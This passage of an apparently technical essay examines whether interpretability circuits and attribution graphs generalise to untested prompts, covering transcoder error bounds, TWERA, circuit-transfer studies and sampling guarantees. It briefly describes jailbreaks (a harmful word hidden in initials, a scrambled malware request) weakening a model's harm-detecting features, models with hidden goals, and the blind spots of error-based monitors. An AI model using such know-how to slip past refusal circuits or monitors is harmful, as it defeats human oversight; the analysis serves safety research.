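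Rudin's argument also assumes that a complete explanation would make the original redundant. That is plausible for a score that depends on a few facts about a defendant, where her alternative is a model simple enough to read. It is less plausible for an attribution graph, which explains one output on one prompt and couldn't replace Haiku however accurate it was. No readable model does what Haiku does. Researchers also study a model with a hidden goal to find out what that particular model is doing, and they couldn't learn that from a different model, even a better one.

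These replies don't answer her point about unknown errors. Error nodes partly address it, because they show where on a prompt the transcoder's prediction failed and by how much. But they don't show where the transcoder predicted correctly by a different method than the original network's, which is the kind of error she was worried about.

### What each field requires

| Field or approach | What it requires before inferring from substitute to target | How attribution graphs compare |
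|---|---|---|
| Calibration (Kennedy and O'Hagan) | A model of the error across inputs and, for extrapolation, outside knowledge of its form | Exact errors on each prompt, but no model of how they vary |
| Reduced basis method | Linear equations, a positive stability constant and a computed residual | No useful bound |
| Validation (Roy and Oberkampf) | Tests in a stated domain, and a larger allowance for error outside it | Tests on selected prompts, with no agreed measure of distance from them |
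| Medical device models (V&V 40) | A stated use, and evidence in proportion to the risk | Possible once someone states the use |
| Surrogative reasoning (Swoyer) | Knowledge of which relations carry over, and in which direction | Interventions can support paths in the graph, but not the absence of other paths |
| Adequacy for purpose (Parker) | Reason to think the model will serve the purpose in the circumstances of use | Good for suggesting mechanisms to test, weaker for safety decisions |
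| LIME | A good fit on altered versions of the input | An exact fit on the prompt, but a poorer one after perturbation |
| Rudin, for high-stakes decisions | A readable model in place of the original | No such model exists for a system like Haiku |

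## When a circuit supports claims about inputs nobody has tried

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, but people who rely on a model want to know what it will do on prompts nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues say circuit research would ideally produce a set of interpretable units whose connections are valid on every input, and they acknowledge that their own graphs are only "locally valid". An engineer who uses a simulation outside its validation domain has the same problem, though she can at least measure how far outside she is, for example in pressure.

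### The argument from tested prompts to a new one

Suppose a researcher has graphs for 20 harmful requests that a model refused. In each graph, features for a particular kind of harm activate "harmful request" features, which lead to the refusal, and interventions in the original model confirm this. She concludes that the model will refuse a 21st request by the same route. Her argument needs five premises:

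1. The circuit explains the 20 refusals.
2. The same features and connections are active on the new request.
3. The transcoder's errors stay small on the new request.
4. Attention moves information between the corresponding words as it did before.
5. No other mechanism switches on and changes the answer.

Only the first premise is about prompts she has tested, and the others can fail on the inputs that matter most. The second failed when a jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words, because Haiku's harm-related features were only weakly active. The third failed on the scrambled request for malware, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

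A researcher who only wants to predict the model's answer may be right even when one of her premises is false, because a different mechanism can also lead to a refusal. But then the circuit doesn't justify her prediction.

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from *component circuits*, whose nodes are a model's own attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. Researchers find them by averaging over a dataset for some task, and test them by disabling the rest of the model. They are coarser than transcoder graphs and contain no substitute network, so a transcoder can't cause their failures. If they don't carry over to new inputs, the reason probably lies in the original model or in the search for circuits, and feature graphs could fail for the same reason.

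### Whether one circuit explains the tested prompts

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to six published component circuits. A circuit passes the equivalence test if, on a random example of the task, it is about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse. The two circuits that people had written into their networks by hand passed this test and two others. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed the equivalence test.

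The other two tests check whether the rest of the model loses all information about the task once the circuit is removed, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. The induction circuit passed both, and a circuit for completing documentation in code passed the second. The remaining two circuits failed every test. Shi and colleagues stress that these circuits are still very different from random subnetworks, so they are best treated as partial explanations of the model's behavior on the prompts used to find them.

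A circuit can also fit all the tested prompts because it contains two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by searching for a single circuit on an equal mixture of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 again means the circuit does as well as the full model.

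| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit shares 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for a single mechanism.

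Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, so this problem doesn't arise until a researcher merges, say, 20 graphs into one diagram of "how the model refuses". Half of the requests might have triggered features for violence, and the other half features for a suspicious style of writing. A new violent request in an ordinary style would then trigger only the violence features, and she couldn't tell from the diagram whether those were enough to produce a refusal.

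### Weights that don't change with the prompt

The second premise is partly true by construction. The virtual weight between two features is a sum over routes, and one of those routes runs straight along the residual stream at a single token position. Ameisen and colleagues compute its weight by adding up the decoder vectors that the source $s$ writes before the target $t$ reads, and multiplying the sum by the target's encoder vector:

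$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{T} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

$V_{st}$ does not depend on the prompt. If it is 1.5, the source adds 6 to the target when the source's activation is 4, and 3 when it is 2. Routes through attention heads have no fixed weight, because they depend on where the heads attend.

So a researcher could in principle list these weights for all pairs of features and get a wiring diagram of the replacement model that covers every input. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and almost every pair has some nonzero weight, an effect called *interference*. Many of these weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on ordinary text.

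Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in 18L, and many were to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that sample. They call this only suggestive of interference, because a larger sample might have contained tokens where the connections matter.

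Their correction multiplies each weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many tokens, the *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) is

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

This is the source's average contribution to the target, with each token weighted by the target's activation on that token. A simpler version averages over all tokens and counts the contribution as zero wherever the target is off. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the weighted version because weak activations are often polysemantic.

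Take a sample of 1,000 tokens in which a source feature is active on 20, always at 5. Target A is active on 40 tokens, always at 4, and 10 of these are among the source's 20. Its weight from the source is 2. Target B is active on 50 tokens, none of them shared with the source, and its weight is 10. For target A,

$$\frac{10 \times 4 \times 5 / 1000}{40 \times 4 / 1000} \times 2 = 1.25 \times 2 = 2.5.$$

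For target B the result is 0, because the two features are never active together. B ranks first by raw weight but drops out of the TWERA ranking.

On ordinary text, TWERA gives the more useful ranking. After the correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the correction uses statistics from collected text, which may not hold for untested inputs. If a strange prompt activates the source at 5 while something else brings B near its threshold, the source adds 50 to B through a connection that TWERA had set to zero. People who write jailbreaks look for odd combinations of topics and styles, so they are more likely than most users to find such a prompt. The unwanted connection may exist only in the transcoder and not in the original model.

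TWERA has other weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small weights get a high TWERA, so the activation statistics do more than remove noise and considerably change which connections look strong. TWERA also covers only the route along the residual stream and, like any correction based on which features are active together, tends to miss inhibition.

That last weakness matters for the fifth premise. Suppose the "harmful request" features push a refusal up by 6, and some feature that was off in all 20 tested prompts would push it down by 9. No experiment on those prompts will reveal that feature. A researcher could find it in the raw weights by listing every feature with a strong negative weight into the refusal features. But the list would also contain a lot of interference, and using TWERA to clear that away would tend to remove the real inhibitors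 too.

### Ten thousand sums and twelve prompts

Restricting the domain works better than correcting the weights. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums in their grid, which left 2,931 features in 18L. Most of the connections among them were interpretable. Features for one of the numbers feed features for a pair, such as "_6 + _9", and these feed features for the sum. Features that promote a number ending in 5 get input from both the "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" features, so the structure the researchers had traced on 36 + 59 is one case of a general pattern.

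This is the best result so far for claims beyond a single prompt. It works because the grid contains every input in the domain, so nothing had to be extrapolated. The connections are still the transcoder's, though, and the interventions in *Circuit Tracing* check them in Haiku only on 36 + 59. The same steps are likely for the other 9,999 sums, but they haven't been checked.

By contrast, no feature was active on all twelve of the prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so a researcher who traced the first prompt and labeled a "say 'during'" feature couldn't count on finding that feature in the next graph. Requiring a feature to be active on all twelve is a strict test, since a feature active on 90% of such prompts would still miss at least one of twelve about 72% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{12}$). But the features also got narrower as the CLT grew, so a larger dictionary reduces the errors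 while making it harder to say that two prompts use the same features.

A claim about a group of features is easier to carry over to new prompts. For example, an analyst might claim that some feature that promotes "during" will be active on the next prompt. If she decides which features belong to the group after seeing the new graph, the claim is almost certain to be true and nearly worthless as a prediction, so she has to fix the rule for membership first. She could use "any feature whose decoder raises the logit of 'during' by at least a stated amount", because someone else could apply that rule to a new prompt and find no active feature that meets it.

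### Moving features between prompts

Birardi and Paulo come closest to such a test on transcoder graphs, since their program assigns features to groups by fixed rules. When they activated one state's features on a prompt about another, the model usually gave the intended capital, so a feature that means "Minnesota" on one prompt usually acts that way on another prompt with the same wording. They let attention respond to the swaps, which makes a success more informative than one with attention frozen.

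The researchers developed the rules on state capitals and applied them unchanged to three other subjects. The swaps worked about as well for book authors as for capitals, but only about a quarter as often for painters. No one could have predicted either result from the one for capitals alone.

Even among the capitals, swapping the city, state and capital features together worked best for only 15% of pairs, and some smaller combination did better for the rest. The best combination depended mostly on the target state. A few states, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, hardly ever worked as targets, perhaps because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability to begin with. These experiments also force features on, so they are evidence of what the features would do if they were active on a new prompt, but they give no evidence that the prompt would activate them.

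### Component circuits on variants of one task

Rai and colleagues directly tested whether component circuits transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, subject matter or complexity but not the task itself. For each variant, they found a circuit in each of up to three models, then ran it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the measurement noise.

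| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so some mechanisms seem to be general. The worst losses came from changing which box a question asked about, a change that a person would hardly notice. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the object in the first box scored 0.93 on questions about the first box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

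A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism, because the circuit search may have missed parts that the second variant needs. Circuits that failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for those that transferred both ways. This difference is some help, but it is small, so it would be hard to predict from overlap alone which circuits will transfer.

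Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B. He divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and measured how much each of the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections mattered for each type. He then grouped the types that had a similar ranking of connections by importance. With a rank correlation cutoff of 0.6, there were about five groups, such as problems where both numbers have the same length and problems where the first is much longer.

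The number of groups depends heavily on that cut-off. At 0.4 all 64 types fall into one group, and 80% of the groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so it would be an overstatement to say there are "five mechanisms for addition". The accuracy figures are firmer evidence that something differs. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, and reversing the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although the sum is the same.

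The grid of 10,000 sums uses numbers from 0 to 99, which have one or two digits, so it covers only four of Sun's 64 types. Haiku is a different and much stronger model, and it may well add long numbers by extending the same steps, but the complete grid gives no evidence about that either way.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer something that sounds like a solution, a circuit with a mathematical guarantee. They delete random examples from the dataset, run an ordinary search for circuits on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component gets into the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each example, the component's place is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most

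$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples that someone has added, removed or replaced. Their usual setting for images is $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which gives 1.17 and rounds down to 1. Larger datasets allow guarantees for up to 59 changes.

The guarantee covers which circuit the search returns, not what the circuit or the model does with an input outside the dataset. For such inputs, Anani and colleagues rely on experiments, and the results look impressive. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, the certified circuits for an image classifier were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits.

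But the full classifier is right on only 7% of those photographs. A circuit that succeeds where the model nearly always fails may represent crocodiles well, but it is a poor guide to how the model will classify a picture of one. The scoring also favours the circuits, because Anani and colleagues test each one only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The right measure of how well a circuit predicts the model's behaviour is its agreement with the model, including on the model's mistakes.

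Certifying behaviour on new inputs is harder. Anani and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who use formal verification to guarantee that a fixed circuit stays faithful when an input changes slightly. Their method relies on exact verifiers, which limits it to small networks and datasets such as handwritten digits.

### Simplified models that match until the data shift

The third and fourth premises assume that a substitute that is accurate on familiar text stays accurate elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with substitutes for attention. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict which bracket closes next, the model has to find the most recent one still open.

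They then simplified the second attention layer, for example by keeping only the few dimensions in which its activations varied most. With just four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On patterns that hadn't, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone using it to forecast the original's behavior would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

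A different simplification was wrong in the other direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its top choice at each step, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so a forecast based on it would have been too optimistic. It matched the original on every other test, including the one on unseen patterns, which were also new data.

A repeat of the first experiment used four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the simplified and original models was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. That head seems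 to perform induction, the copying mechanism from the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

Friedman and colleagues used tiny models and simplified one component at a time, and none of their substitutes was a transcoder, but their explanation could apply to transcoders too. They explain that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to fit it, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and drops fainter signals that the model needs only in harder cases. A transcoder's training loss also rewards it most for reproducing large, common parts of the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on a broad range of text and matching the model's activations at every layer will reduce the problem, but they say neither guarantees it.

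### How far an early error can grow

Friedman and colleagues' results come from particular datasets. One could try to prove instead that the replacement model stays close to the original on *every* input. The layer-by-layer bound in the previous section used a limit on how much the original's layers magnify differences. It needed the transcoder's error on the replacement model's distorted activations, which the error nodes don't record. A limit on the replacement model's layers avoids that problem. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the original's residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, taken over all positions together, and $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ the replacement model's. Let $F_{\ell}$ and $\hat{F}_{\ell}$ be the functions that each model's layer applies to the stream, with per-layer transcoders for simplicity. The gap after the layer is

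$$\lVert \hat{F}_{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell}) - F_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat{F}_{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell}) - \hat{F}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) \rVert + \lVert \hat{F}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) - F_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) \rVert.$$

The last term is the size of the transcoder's error on the original's own activations, which is what the error nodes record. Call it $\varepsilon_{\ell}$. For the other term, suppose the replacement layer never magnifies the difference between two inputs by more than a factor $K$, its *Lipschitz constant*. Writing $g_{\ell}$ for the gap on entering layer $\ell$,

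$$g_{\ell+1} \le \varepsilon_{\ell} + K g_{\ell}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad g_{L+1} \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} K^{L-\ell}\, \varepsilon_{\ell}.$$

Each later layer multiplies an error by $K$. With $K = 1.5$ and 16 layers remaining, the factor is $1.5^{16}$, or about 657, so an early error of 0.01 could become a gap of 6.6. With $K = 1.1$, the factor would be only 4.6. The result therefore depends almost entirely on $K$, which nobody has measured for these models.

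For a JumpReLU transcoder, no finite $K$ exists. If a feature has a threshold of 4, its activation is 0 at a pre-activation of 3.999 and 4.001 at a pre-activation of 4.001. The input changes by 0.002 and the output by about 4, which is 2,000 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold from opposite sides.

Going back to a limit on the original network's layers would avoid the jumps, since those layers contain no JumpReLU features, but the unrecorded errors would be a problem again. A researcher could instead check on one input that the gap is too small to push any feature across its threshold. As long as no feature switches on or off, the transcoder is linear and has a finite $K$. But with hundreds of thousands of features in each layer, some will usually be very close to their thresholds.

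### What a sample of prompts can guarantee

Statistics gives a far more usable number, for a narrower claim. Suppose a researcher draws 300 prompts at random from some population, such as last month's requests to a chatbot, and the circuit correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on all of them. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

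$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If a researcher tests a circuit on 300 prompts drawn at random from a population and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the circuit fails on at most about 1% of prompts from that population. When there are no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts tested. For twelve prompts, the exact limit is 22%.

This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about layers, thresholds or constants, but it holds only if the researcher chooses the prompts at random, decides beforehand what counts as a failure, and hasn't used the same prompts to find the circuit. The published case studies don't meet these conditions, since researchers picked the prompts, often because the graphs were readable. Annotating a graph takes one to two hours, so 300 graphs would take 300 to 600 hours, and in practice a program would have to do the checking.

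The limit holds only for the population she sampled. Last month's requests include few attempts to get around the model's rules, and next month someone may invent a new way to do so. A 1% failure rate also doesn't rule out rare events. If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 300 prompts will miss it 99.97% of the time.

### Error size as a warning

Researchers can check any new prompt by running the original model on it, computing the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and comparing it with the errors on the prompts they have tested. If the error is unusually large, the third premise has failed and the circuit doesn't support any claim about that prompt. The transcoder for $|x|$ that was trained only on positive numbers would fail this check at $x = -2$.

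A simple version would flag any prompt whose errors are larger than those on 99% of ordinary prompts and send it to a person. One ordinary prompt in a hundred would then raise a false alarm. Because an error's size is a poor guide to its effect, some alarms would also come from errors that don't affect the answer. Measuring how much the errors contribute to the features in the circuit would be better.

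A small error is much less informative than a large one. The CLT that skipped a step in the Boolean network had zero error on all 16 inputs. Choices of where to attend produce no error, so the fourth premise can be false without producing one. Small errors can also add up to a large change in the output, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that low reconstruction error doesn't always come with agreement between the whole models.

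The fifth premise can also fail without producing large errors. On a new request, the transcoder might predict every MLP output well by using features that were never active on the tested prompts. Also measuring how much of the influence runs through the "harmful request" features would catch some of these cases. If that share was at least 60% on each of the 20 refusals but is only 10% on the new prompt, the model is doing something the circuit doesn't describe, even if the errors are small.

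Both checks can run only after the model has read the prompt. A company could run them before showing the answer to a user and hold back cases that look unfamiliar, though it would have to run the transcoders on every request. This can reveal when a circuit has stopped applying, but it can't forecast such failures for someone deciding whether to release the model.
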